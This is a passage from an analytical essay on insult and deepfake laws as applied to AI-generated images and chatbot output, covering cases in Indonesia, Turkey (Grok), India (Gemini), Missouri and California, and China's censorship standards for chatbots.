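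On 11 May the police suspended SSS's detention after she, her parents, her lawyer and the university requested it. The police cited humanitarian grounds and her studies. *ITB student apologizes for posting Prabowo-Jokowi kissing meme* (Izzuddin, 2025) reports that her lawyer apologised to both men and said she regretted making and sharing the image. The university thanked the president and the police chief, and promised to develop her character. *Police release ITB student arrested over 'indecent' meme* (Uli and Indra, 2025) noted that it was unclear whether the police would drop the case. There seems to have been no public report since then of a trial or a formal end to the case.

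Her defenders read the image as a comment on a political bargain. Prabowo and Jokowi were once rivals, but Jokowi later supported Prabowo, whose vice-president is Jokowi's son. In VOI's *Prabowo Subianto And Jokowi's Kiss Meme* (2025), Teuku Harza Mauludi, a political researcher at the University of Indonesia, describes the meme as a dig at such transactional politics. He compares it with the Trump and Putin mural, and with the 1990 painting on the Berlin Wall of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev kissing East Germany's Erich Honecker. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Satire is protected speech* (2025) argued that nobody who knew Indonesian politics, including the police, would conclude from the image that the two men were in a relationship.

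The comparison with the murals is good but incomplete, because passers-by can see that a mural is painted, while an AI image can look like a photograph. (The Berlin mural did copy a photograph of a real kiss from 1979.) SSS's joke therefore relied more on viewers knowing the two men. Most viewers in Indonesia did know them, and the scene was improbable enough for them to recognise it as a joke.

People gave several reasons for considering the image indecent. Jokowi himself said that it went too far and that democracy has limits. Harza regarded it as satire but explained that many Indonesians are not used to seeing two men kiss and took it as an attack on the leaders' sexuality. Farizal Pranata Bahri, a criminal law specialist, defended the police by arguing that the head of state is a symbol of government whose honour the law must protect. He also argued that the manipulation offence covers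 turning a real photograph into a meme or caricature that resembles the original.

The objection about sexuality has some force as criticism of the joke, which relies partly on the idea that a kiss between men is embarrassing. A gay Indonesian might reasonably dislike it for that reason. But this is a complaint about taste, or what the joke implies about gay people, and it does not show that the image wronged Prabowo. His office said he had no problem with it.

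Farizal's other arguments are weaker. His argument about honour is relevant to an insult law, which the police had not invoked. His reading of the manipulation offence would criminalise almost anyone who edits a politician's photograph as a joke, even if no one believed the result. If the offence is about making false data seem authentic, liability should depend on whether the image was likely to fool people, and there is little sign that this one was.

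Rights groups objected to the charges as well as the arrest. In CNN Indonesia's *Rights groups criticise student's arrest over Jokowi-Prabowo kissing meme* (2025), Usman Hamid of Amnesty International Indonesia accused the police of using morality as a pretext this time. He pointed out that the Constitutional Court had just ruled that causing unrest on social media was not a crime.

The choice of law affects the statistics too. CNN Indonesia's *Bakom* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government's communications agency claimed nobody had been arrested for allegedly insulting the president in Prabowo's first two years. SSS was arrested in that period, so the claim can be true only in the sense that the police classified her offence as something else. The manipulation charge is still used against other students. *Khariq Anhar Dihukum 5 Bulan Penjara Terkait Kasus Timpa Teks Demo Agustus*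 (Simanjuntak, 2026) reports that in the same month a Jakarta court sentenced Khariq Anhar, from the University of Riau, to five months in prison for manipulating electronic information in a post during the August 2025 protests.

### The altered video from Cimahi

Police in West Java received a report on 3 August 2026 about a social media post that combined an AI-edited picture of Prabowo with hostile commentary. They arrested an office worker from Cimahi, identified as FG, in the Surabaya area, according to Republika's *Manipulasi Gambar Presiden Prabowo Pakai AI, Karyawan Swasta di Cimahi Ditangkap* (2026). The OECD's *AI-Generated Manipulated Video of President Prabowo Leads to Arrest in Cimahi*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the post as a video with misleading statements and lists the charges as identity theft and spreading misinformation.

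Accounts of the case differ. Liputan6's *Ini Motif Tiga Warga Cimahi Bikin Deepfake AI dan Ancam Prabowo* (2026) reports that three Cimahi residents were arrested for a deepfake and for threats, which probably combines FG's case with that of the two Threads suspects. It says the motive was to make an account more popular.

If the OECD entry is right, the complaint against FG differs in kind from the one against SSS. A video that shows a president speaking invented words may lead viewers to believe he said them, whereas the kissing image gave them nothing comparable to believe. A state has a legitimate interest in preventing such deception. However, the published accounts contain too little detail about the video to show that it was likely to deceive anyone, and the police spokesman mentioned the negative commentary as well as the editing. It is unclear whether officers would have pursued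 FG as far as Surabaya over an equally false video that made Prabowo look good.

### Images that need permission

The United Arab Emirates' National Media Authority warned in September 2026 against using AI to generate images or videos of national symbols or public figures without prior official approval (Ata, 2026, *UAE warns against AI-generated images of national symbols, public figures without approval*). The authority based the warning on media rules that require respect for the system of government and national symbols and forbid misleading material. The reported warning makes no exception for flattering portrayals, or for cartoons that nobody could mistake for photographs.

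In June 2026, Thailand's Internal Security Operations Command issued a narrower warning about circulating pictures of the king and queen, made or altered with AI. The pictures showed them at a ceremony for moving the remains of Princess Bajrakitiyabha, the king's eldest daughter. According to Nation Thailand, the command objected that the pictures did not match the facts and that their makers wanted to stir emotion and attract clicks. It told people to check such material with state agencies, the royal household or reliable news outlets, and warned them about the Computer-Related Crime Act. It did not call the pictures insulting. Pictures of a royal couple in mourning may well have been sympathetic, but the warning would still apply to them.

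An insult law forbids degrading the leader, with or without permission. The UAE's approval rule requires permission for a picture even if it degrades no one. A fan's unapproved portrait of a sheikh on a white horse would break the approval rule but not an insult law, while a rude joke about him told over dinner would break only an insult law. Controlling a leader's image is therefore a separate aim from preventing insult, even if the same officials pursue both.

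There is a sensible case for some control, because even flattering fakes can do harm. A fake of a ruler recommending an investment scheme could cost people their savings, and a fake of a sick leader in good health could mislead a whole country. Those dangers justify a rule against realistic fakes made to deceive, but not a requirement to get approval for an obvious fan invention like the sheikh on his horse. A provider that fully complied with the UAE's warning would have to block that portrait too, and would then be enforcing official control over who may depict public figures at all.

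### How courts treat satire

The leading American case arose from a mock drinks advertisement that *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed in 1983. In it, Jerry Falwell, a television evangelist and conservative campaigner, appeared to describe his first sexual experience as a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom of the page labelled it a parody not to be taken seriously. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the text as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress.

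The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). It held that a public figure cannot recover for distress caused by such a publication without showing that it contained a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The justices thought "outrageousness" was too subjective a standard, since jurors could use it to punish views they disliked. They also pointed to the long history of cruel political cartoons. Under this rule, it hardly matters in American law whether an item only degrades its target, because liability depends almost entirely on whether the item states a fact and whether readers would believe it.

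The European Court of Human Rights gives more weight to the speaker's point. In 2008 Hervé Eon, a French activist, held up a small placard as President Nicolas Sarkozy's car was about to pass. It read, roughly, "get lost, you sad prick", which Sarkozy had notoriously said to a man who refused to shake his hand. A French court gave Eon a suspended fine of 30 euros for insulting the president. In *Eon v. France* (2013) the European court found that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It accepted that the phrase was offensive taken literally, but it treated Eon's use of the president's own words to mock him as satire, which exaggerates and distorts to provoke. The judges worried that punishing Eon would discourage others from using satire to comment on public matters.

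Taken out of context, Eon's placard looks like the vulgar remark in the table. It was satire because it repeated President Sarkozy's own words back to him. The French press had widely reported those words, but the placard did not attribute them, so a filter that examined only its text would misclassify it.

The problem of satire mistaken for a recording, which neither court had to address, arose in California. Governor Gavin Newsom had denounced Kohls's Harris video, and in September 2024 he signed AB 2839, which allowed lawsuits over digitally made or altered election content that would look authentic to a reasonable person and was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects. Satire was exempt only if it carried a prescribed disclaimer. Kohls sued at once, and the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, later joined the case.

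Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 that October and ruled for the satirists in August 2025. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) permanently bars the state from enforcing the law against them. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, citing 2024 robocalls that imitated Joe Biden and told people in New Hampshire not to vote, but he objected to the law's breadth. Defamation requires real damage to a person, and fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie. AB 2839 required neither, and it let anyone who received the content sue.

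The state argued that parody fell outside the law because it does not claim to be authentic. Mendez replied that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and the state itself had said earlier that a voter might think the Harris video was real. At the hearing, its lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video. Mendez reasonably counted this uncertainty against the law, since a comedian could hardly be expected to know the answer if the state did not.

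He also objected that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. A good test of any rule that officials describe as a defence against deception is whether it covers both kinds. If the aim is to stop people believing false things, officials should also worry about a fake of the president rescuing a child from a flood. A rule that covers only damaging fakes protects leaders at least as much as it protects voters.

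California's appeal concerns a companion law, AB 2655, which would make large platforms remove or label such content. Mendez had found that AB 2655 conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In January 2026, the state asked an appeals court to revive it, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. That month, a federal judge in Hawaii, Shanlyn Park, struck down that state's law on deceptive election media. The Federalist's *In a big win for free speech judge blocks Hawaii law* (2026) reports that first offenders faced up to 30 days in jail under the law.

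### Whether a label spoils the joke

Both judges thought that a label would ruin the satire, even though it would let viewers see the scene while telling them that it is invented. Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke", and Park used the same sentence.

This argument has some merit. Many parodies work by letting the audience believe them for a second or two, and a notice at the start prevents that. But Mendez was ruling on an unusually clumsy notice, so large that it would often have filled the screen, and he cited no experiment on whether people laugh less at labelled satire. He also refused to save the rule by dropping the size requirement, but for a different reason. The state would then have required comedians to label their work while serious attempts to deceive went unlabelled.

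Experience suggests that a discreet label damages satire much less than a prominent one. *Hustler*'s parody carried a discreet label and still enraged its target. Kohls marked his own video as a parody, and his lawyers say his videos have had millions of views. Readers who recognise the Babylon Bee's name have in effect read a label before they reach the joke.

Discreet labels are easy to lose. Downloading and reposting a video leaves its caption behind, and cropping a picture removes the small print. A notice across the middle of the image survives both, but it is the kind most likely to spoil the joke, so no single design will suit both satirists and the people who might be fooled.

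How much labelling matters depends on the item. A limerick needs no label because nobody would mistake it for a recording. The image of the kissing presidents could have carried a small "AI-generated" mark in one corner with almost no harm to the joke, though this would not have satisfied people who objected to the kiss. People are likely to believe an imitation of a leader's real voice, and the damage could be serious, so losing some comic timing to a label seems acceptable. A realistic fake confession is much less deceptive, and might even be funny, if it has a clear label that stays attached.

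## Who is speaking when a chatbot insults a leader

Legislators wrote insult laws for people who choose their own words. Hervé Eon knew what his placard said when he held it up, and the student in Bandung had seen the image of the presidents kissing before she posted it. A chatbot's user may first see an insult at the same time as everyone else, and the staff of the company behind the chatbot may never see it.

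Criminal law usually punishes an insult only if somebody intended it. Turkey's Penal Code generally requires intent for a crime, and it rules out criminal penalties for companies, apart from measures such as confiscation or the loss of a licence. A Turkish prosecutor who wants to punish a chatbot's insult therefore has to find a person who meant it. That person could be the user who asked, someone at the provider or someone at the platform that published the reply, but there may be no such person. It helps to ask whether each of them chose the words, could have foreseen them and could have stopped them.

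### Testing the candidates

A user who asks for a filthy poem about the president's mother chooses the victim and the tone, but not the words, and could have prevented the poem by not asking. A user who asks when the president was born and gets an obscenity did not ask for it and had no reason to expect it. The hard case is a user who asks a chatbot known for swearing to give a frank opinion of the president, because a court would have to work out what that user expected.

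Where the answer appears also matters. In a private chat, only the person who asked for the insult sees it. Turkey's ordinary insult offence requires an insult made in the victim's absence to reach at least three people, which a private chat normally would not do. On X, anyone can get a public reply from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, by mentioning its account. The request therefore triggers publication of an answer the user has not yet read.

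Nobody at the provider picks the words of a particular answer. But a company that tells its chatbot to be less restrained can expect rude answers about politicians within days, even if it cannot predict which politicians or how rude. It also has the most control, since it can rewrite the system prompt or add a filter. This is a decent argument for civil liability or regulation, which can be based on carelessness, but a poor one for a charge of insult, which requires that someone meant to insult the president in question.

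Grok posted a false claim about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. In a civil case in September 2025, a Hamburg court treated the claim as xAI's own statement and barred the company from repeating it. Because the claim was a false statement of fact, the court did not need to find that anyone at xAI meant to harm Campact.

In July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user over child abuse images, arguing that users should be held responsible for such output, according to CHIP Online's *xAI ilk kez Grok kullanıcısını mahkemeye verdi* (2026). Masnick and Bode (2026) point out in *Grok stories* that people are suing xAI over images from the same chatbot. The company's argument is reasonable when a user deliberately asks for something illegal, but it does not excuse a provider that has made such requests easy to fulfil.

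Grok's replies appear on X automatically, so X could not have read them first. But X had chosen that arrangement, and it could delete a reply once someone reported it. Many legal systems do not hold platforms liable for what their users post until the platforms are notified of it. That defence fits X poorly because xAI had bought X in March 2025, so the same group produced the replies and ran the platform that published them.

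Sometimes no one will qualify as the speaker of an insult, though it may still be reasonable to ask the chatbot's operator to block it. The chatbot itself is not a useful defendant. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its customer-service chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for what appeared on its website.

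If a user asks a chatbot to insult a leader, the user is the closest thing to a speaker. An insult that nobody asked for often has no speaker in the sense that an insult law requires, which leaves the question of who should take it down.

### Grok in Turkey

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced on X that Grok had improved significantly. Two days later xAI announced changes to Grok's system prompt. According to bianet, a Turkish news site, the new instructions allowed politically incorrect content if arguments supported it and required Grok to treat mainstream media as potentially biased.

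Users in Turkey soon asked Grok for profanity about politicians and social media personalities, and it produced explicit insults against Erdoğan, Atatürk and others, according to bianet's *Turkish prosecutors investigate X's Grok AI after offensive content targeting Erdoğan, Atatürk*. Some of the insults were about the mothers and wives of the people named. A pro-government channel reported that Erdoğan's late mother was among the targets.

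The posts spread late on 8 July. The Ankara chief public prosecutor opened an inquiry without waiting for a complaint and asked a court to restrict access. The court agreed early on 9 July and sent its order to the telecommunications regulator, BTK. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches probe into AI chatbot Grok over hateful content* lists the suspected offences as insulting Atatürk's memory, insulting the president and publicly denigrating religious values.

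Unlike the inquiry, the order to block the posts relied on Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law, which allows urgent blocking to protect life, property, national security, public order or public health, or to prevent crime. The article does not list protecting reputation as a ground. A prosecutor could argue that insulting the president is a crime and that blocking prevents more of it, but the court cited national security and public order. Nobody seems to have explained how a chatbot's remarks about Erdoğan's mother would cause disorder.

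*Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*, by İFÖD, a Turkish free-expression association that tracks blocked content, argues that politicians and businesses now routinely use Article 8/A to manage their reputations. They used to have embarrassing material blocked under another article, on personality rights, until the Constitutional Court annulled it. İFÖD counted 179 decisions under Article 8/A in 2025, covering more than 6,300 web addresses. The Constitutional Court has also told judges to use Article 8/A only for obvious violations that clearly threaten public order, but İFÖD found no sign of that test in any of the 1,388 decisions it identified from 2020 to 2025. İFÖD campaigns against these orders, and its description of them is hardly neutral, but the order against Grok closely matches the pattern it describes.

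### Fifty posts or the whole service

The first reports differed on what the court had blocked. Associated Press' *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok* (2025) described a ban on the chatbot, as did bianet that day, but Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* reported that the court had blocked "some content". The transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, then told reporters that Grok was not restricted. He said the government had passed more than 50 removal requests to X and might still impose a full ban. Grok was still working in Turkey when Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* appeared some days later.

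İFÖD later identified the order as decision 2025/8170 of the Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, dated 9 July, and put the number of blocked posts at 50. X deleted some of them and geo-blocked the rest in Turkey, so the early reports of a complete ban were wrong about what happened in practice.

They may have been partly right about what the court ordered. bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*, from September 2025, refers to an order against all of Grok that nobody carried out, separate from the ruling on the 50 posts. İFÖD's account mentions no such order in July. The confusion may come from the prosecutor's application, which, according to Hürriyet Daily News, covered accounts linked to Grok as well as particular posts.

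In September, a court issued a wider order to block Grok's entire X account, again citing national security and public order. İFÖD reports that X did not apply this order or a similar one against the account of Ask Perplexity, another AI service. Even if X had complied, people in Turkey would only have lost the ability to summon Grok into a public conversation, and could still have used it in its own chat window.

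xAI responded to the July affair by removing posts, limiting Grok to images in some settings and saying that it had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posted it. It later reversed the change that had loosened the filters. The Turkish order probably deserves little of the credit, because Grok had also praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies that week, and xAI was facing anger well beyond Turkey.

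Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe* quotes Gönenç Gürkaynak, a lawyer for X in Turkey, who said he could not have predicted that Grok would face "direct criminal prosecution". Strictly speaking, Grok could not be prosecuted, since a program cannot be a defendant. There seems to be no public report that prosecutors charged a user or anyone at xAI, or that they formally closed the inquiry. In practice, the case ended with the blocking of the posts, so the authorities did not need to identify a speaker. Yurtsever (2025) observes in *Regulating AI Speech In Turkey* that blocking works without finding the developer or collecting a fine from a company abroad.

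Courts have since used the same power against Grok posts that were not insults. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) reports that the press freedom monitor Expression Interrupted found 12 blocked posts in four cases up to August 2026. The posts concerned allegations of favouritism in public hiring, stock market manipulation, irregularities in an academic appointment and fake diplomas. The first case dates from February 2025. If that date is right, the July order was not the first against Grok, although most coverage said it was.

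Blocking these 12 posts is harder to defend than blocking the obscene ones. An allegation that a deputy minister's relative got a government job without sitting the exam is far more useful to voters than a chatbot's insult about the president's mother. If the allegation is false, the deputy minister can sue or publish the exam result.

### A bill that names the speaker

A Turkish bill introduced in November 2025 would define who is legally responsible for what an AI system produces. According to *Amendment Proposal Regarding AI Systems In Türkiye* (Yalçın, 2025), the bill would treat a user who directs an AI system to commit a crime as the perpetrator. It would also raise the penalty by half for developers whose design or training of the system enables the crime. Content providers and developers would share responsibility for carrying out some removal orders within six hours.

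The rule for users is sensible for deliberate requests, and the word "directs" should exclude people who ask an innocent question and get abuse. The rule for developers is much too broad. Any model that can write a poem can write an insulting poem, so almost every developer has "enabled" insult in some sense. Yalçın notes that the bill does not define an AI developer, and that the clause is placed among the provisions on insult even though it covers every crime in the code.

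Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing content moderation obligations within an AI legal framework* (2025) lists the bill as under deliberation. The Justice Ministry has since been considering a narrower measure. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye considers labeling requirements for AI-generated content* reported in November 2026 that the next package of judicial reforms might require labels on generated images and audio. Such labels would not address text like Grok's, which readers already knew came from a chatbot.

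### "Is Modi a fascist?"

The Indian case began in February 2024 with a much politer answer. A user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Narendra Modi was a fascist, and screenshots of the reply spread on X. Gemini answered that Modi had been accused of implementing policies "some experts have characterized as fascist". It attributed the accusations to factors including his party's Hindu nationalist ideology, its crackdown on dissent and its use of violence against religious minorities.

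Gemini's answers about other leaders were more guarded. Accounts differ on which leaders the comparison covered, but Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky appear most often. Its answer about Trump reportedly described elections as a complex topic with fast-changing information and suggested a Google search, while its answer about Zelensky called the question complex and contested.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior minister for information technology, wrote on X on 23 February that the answer directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) of the country's IT Rules and several provisions of the criminal code. Rule 3(1)(b) lists kinds of content that online intermediaries must make reasonable efforts to keep off their services, including obscenity, some kinds of misinformation and anything that threatens India's unity. It does not mention insulting a prime minister, and the government had removed defamation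 from the list in 2022. Chandrasekhar did not say which item he meant.

Rule 3(1)(b) also raises the question of authorship, because it applies to intermediaries. In Indian law, an intermediary handles information on behalf of somebody else and is protected from liability for what other people say if it follows the rules. Gemini, however, composed the answer itself. If that makes Google the author, Rule 3(1)(b) is the wrong rule, though Google would also lose the protection. It is odd to accuse Google of bias if the user is the author.

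### What the answer asserted

Gemini's first claim is that people have accused Modi of pursuing policies that some experts call fascist. This differs from calling Modi a fascist because it attributes the accusation to others and applies the word to his policies. The claim was true, since scholars and commentators had described his policies that way. It was also vague, since it named none of the experts and did not mention that others disagreed.

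The second claim is weaker. It presents the "crackdown" and the "use of violence" as established facts on which the critics relied, though its opening words, about what the accusations are based on, make it look like more reporting. Attributing Hindu nationalism to the party is uncontroversial, because the party embraces a version of it. But the use of violence against minorities is a serious factual accusation, which the party rejects, and here it has no attribution of its own. A careful editor would have kept the word "fascist" and rewritten the clause about violence.

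Reporting that critics use a word is different from using it. "Critics call him a fascist" is true if they do, even if they are being unfair, whereas "he is a fascist" is a judgement that the speaker has to defend. A chatbot that could not report such judgements would be of little use for learning about politics, because they make up much of political debate.

Attribution does not excuse everything, though. English defamation law generally treats someone who repeats a false accusation as if they had made it, so "critics say he took a bribe" can be as risky as "he took a bribe". An answer can also mislead by quoting only a leader's enemies. Neither problem was serious in Gemini's first claim, since "fascist" is mostly a matter of opinion when applied to policies, and the user had asked about that opinion.

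Chandrasekhar had a better case on unequal treatment, which is a separate complaint from insult. An answer can be fair to Modi and still be part of an unfair pattern if the same chatbot refuses to discuss similar accusations against Trump. Google could have fixed the inequality by making the chatbot as frank about Trump, but that would not have satisfied anyone who thought the answer insulted Modi.

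Google's election restrictions may explain part of the difference. In December 2023 Google said it would restrict its chatbot's answers about the coming American election, in which Trump was a candidate. It announced similar restrictions for India only on 12 March 2024, after the row. The chatbot's answer about Trump mentioned elections, which suggests that the American restriction produced it. That restriction would not explain the chatbot's caution about Zelensky.

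### Why one screenshot does not show a policy

Pranesh Prakash, a lawyer who co-founded the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, pointed out that the same prompt can yield different answers. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random from the more likely options, so one user may get a blunt answer and the next a refusal even if the provider has changed nothing.

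Suppose Gemini had declined half of all questions about whether a leader was a fascist, whoever the leader was. A user who asked once each about Modi, Trump and Zelensky would still have had a one-in-eight chance of getting an answer only about Modi. The chance that somebody would post such a result is much higher, because many people were trying such questions and few would share three refusals.

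A fair test would ask the model the same question about each leader dozens of times, each time in a new conversation, and compare how often it answered. Such a test might have shown a real bias in Google's model, and even a model that gives an unfair answer one time in ten gives it to many people. But a screenshot cannot show whether an answer came from a policy or from chance, and it is very weak evidence that anyone at Google intended to harm Modi.

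### India's advisory and its newer rules

Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini might not always be reliable on current events and political topics. Chandrasekhar replied that being unreliable did not exempt a platform from the law.

On 1 March 2024 Chandrasekhar's ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to people in India. It also told them to prevent bias and threats to election integrity. Read literally, the permission requirement would have covered almost every chatbot, since all of them are unreliable to some degree. After objections from the industry, Chandrasekhar said the advisory was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. A revised version on 15 March dropped the permission requirement but still asked companies to label unreliable models. It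 was doubtful whether either version was legally binding.

Amendments to India's IT Rules that took effect in February 2026 require labels on realistic generated audio, images and video, and cut the time for obeying an official removal order from 36 hours to three. The definition of generated content does not cover plain text, so Gemini's answer about Modi would not need a label. Rule 3(1)(b) still applies, and three hours is very little time for a company to decide whether an order to remove a political answer is lawful.

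### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots, asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, put Donald Trump last. Bailey argued that this ignored plain facts, such as Trump's decision to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. He demanded internal records on how the companies shaped their chatbots' answers, and suggested that they might have broken Missouri's consumer protection law. According to press reports, Microsoft's chatbot had apparently declined to rank the presidents.

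Bailey complained about accuracy, but facts alone can't determine how presidents rank on antisemitism. The order depends on how much weight people give to, say, moving an embassy compared with a president's remarks about extremists, and they will disagree about that. Any ranking also has to put someone last. Bailey would have had a much better case if a chatbot had invented an antisemitic quotation and attributed it to Trump.

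Consumer law could still apply if a company advertised its chatbot as neutral while secretly training it to disparage one party. That would be deception about a product, and the best place to look for evidence would be the company's internal records. A handful of rankings is weak evidence, for the reason Prakash gave. Bailey also faced a constitutional obstacle that the Turkish and Indian officials did not. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. That case was about social media feeds, and courts have not yet settled how far the same protection covers a chatbot's answers.

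### How the complaints compare

| | Turkey, July 2025 | India, February 2024 | Missouri, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot produced | Obscene abuse in public replies | An attributed answer to a loaded question | A ranking of presidents |
| Main complaint | Insult | Bias and unlawful content | Bias presented as fact |
| Law cited | Three insult offences; Article 8/A for the blocking | Rule 3(1)(b); unnamed criminal provisions | Consumer protection law |
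| Official act | Court order | Minister's post, then an advisory | Letters demanding records |
| Direct effect | X removed or hid 50 posts | Google said it had addressed the problem | None automatic |

In each case, an official objected to answers that were unkind to a leader from his own political side. He treated the provider or its product as the speaker without showing that any person had chosen the words. Bailey probably would not have written to four companies if their chatbots had ranked Joe Biden last.

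Only the Turkish complaint was about insult in the ordinary sense, and only it was backed by a court order. The Indian and American officials had less legal force, complained about milder words, and used the more respectable language of accuracy and fairness. If Turkish officials had asked X to delete the remarks about Erdoğan's mother under a general rule against sexual abuse of private individuals, few people would have objected. They relied on national security instead, and a court later used the same ground to block posts about fake diplomas.

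Officials can change what a chatbot says without issuing a binding order. Google's restrictions for India in March 2024 covered election questions, including ones no minister had complained about. For a worried provider, refusing to discuss politicians is the easiest way to satisfy both officials who complain of insult and those who complain of bias, but it leaves users without an answer.

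## How Chinese chatbots are made to avoid Xi Jinping

A Chinese provider has to satisfy officials before the public can use its chatbot, whereas Google restricted Gemini's election answers in India after a minister had complained. Chinese companies' own engineers therefore do most of the work of shielding Xi Jinping, and have to turn rules about "state power" and the "national image" into word lists, training examples and filters.

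### From the 2023 Measures to a safety standard

China's main rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, by the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, sets out the main provisions. Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids inciting people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, harming the nation's image, and undermining social stability. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before release. The CAC counted 238 services that completed this filing in 2024.

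Engineers programming a model to avoid "harming the nation's image" must decide what that means, and much of the detail is in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but officials can use it when they register and test services, so a company would be unwise to ignore it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

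The standard lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of core socialist values. Its main numbers are these:

| What the provider prepares or checks | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Manual check of 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries, with 200 for each of the eight risks | Weekly updates |
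| Test questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 90% of sampled answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90 per cent requirement applies to the model's output before any other program has processed it. A provider therefore has to train the model to avoid the listed risks, because a filter applied afterwards does not help it meet the requirement. The effects of that training remain in the weights if the company later publishes them. The requirement still allows one in ten sampled answers to fail, which leaves many for a filter to catch.

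The standard limits how often a model can refuse questions it should answer. These questions must include some about China's political system, image and history, so a model that refused to discuss China at all would fail. But a candid answer about the political system might count as harming the national image. The safest reply is often to repeat the official line, which avoids both a refusal and a risky opinion. The standard does not require this, but it makes a model more likely to pass the tests.

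It is less clear how strictly officials apply these numbers. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that the more demanding requirements can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how often they release new models. But the CAC does enforce the rules in general. According to Pan and Xu, it ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025, and in its public report it described BaiChuan giving up questionable data sources. It also praised other companies for blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately.

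### Whether any rule names Xi

Neither Article 4 of the Measures nor the standard's list of risks mentions Xi, his offices or leaders in general. The standard lists defamation of another person's reputation or honour, which protects everyone equally, and has a catch-all for anything that other laws prohibit. Any other protection for the leader has to come from the phrases about state power, national interests and national image.

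The bans on inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and harming the national image are a poor fit for jokes. A limerick about Xi's haircut does not incite anyone to overthrow the system, and it harms the national image only if the leader and the nation are in some sense the same. Thailand's Constitutional Court said this about the king and the nation, but Chinese providers have to infer it from the rules on generated content.

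The keyword lists might show what providers have inferred, but each company compiles its own, and the standard gives no sample entries. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an article from early 2024, Yu described filters that reacted to the names of Communist Party leaders and made the user restart the conversation. The companies, several steps removed from the published rule, therefore seem to add Xi's name themselves.

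Leaving this decision to companies probably makes the protection broader, because a company may lose permission to operate if it lets an insult through but will at most lose a customer if it blocks a harmless question. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues cite reports in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that authorities ordered two AI sites to close in July 2023 for operating without meeting the legal requirements. The standard's limit on refusals discourages unnecessary blocking, but only for the kinds of question that the provider includes in its test.

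### How the authorities justify the rules

Chinese officials defend these rules on security grounds, and in these documents they do not appeal to reverence for Xi. According to the standard's introduction, generative AI is convenient but has brought new cybersecurity risks that make safety baselines urgent. The Chinese word for safety, *ānquán*, also means security. In the standard it covers violence, obscenity, terrorism and ethnic hatred as well as subversion and harm to the national image. A company that tunes its model to avoid political trouble can therefore describe the work as AI safety, much as an American company would describe training a model not to help with bombs.

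The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, quotes the CAC's aim of balancing "development and security". The Measures are similarly meant to encourage innovation while protecting privacy and public safety. On this view, a chatbot that talks to millions of people could spread falsehoods or help mobilise a crowd, and the state should deal with that risk before the chatbot is released.

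The public safety argument for these restrictions is partly reasonable. Many governments worry about chatbots that invent facts or help people plan violence, and some want to test powerful models before release. But justifying a block on these grounds requires explaining how the particular answer would endanger the public. In 2025, several Chinese services blocked answers about who leads the country, and the argument gives no reason to think those answers would be dangerous.

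### Training text and tuning

A provider can first keep unwanted text out of its training data. Under the standard, it must sample each source before collecting from it, reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, and sample the text again after collection. Any foreign text must be combined with domestic text in reasonable proportions. Decades of censorship have already removed much of the political criticism from the Chinese internet, so training data drawn mostly from it would contain few jokes about Xi.

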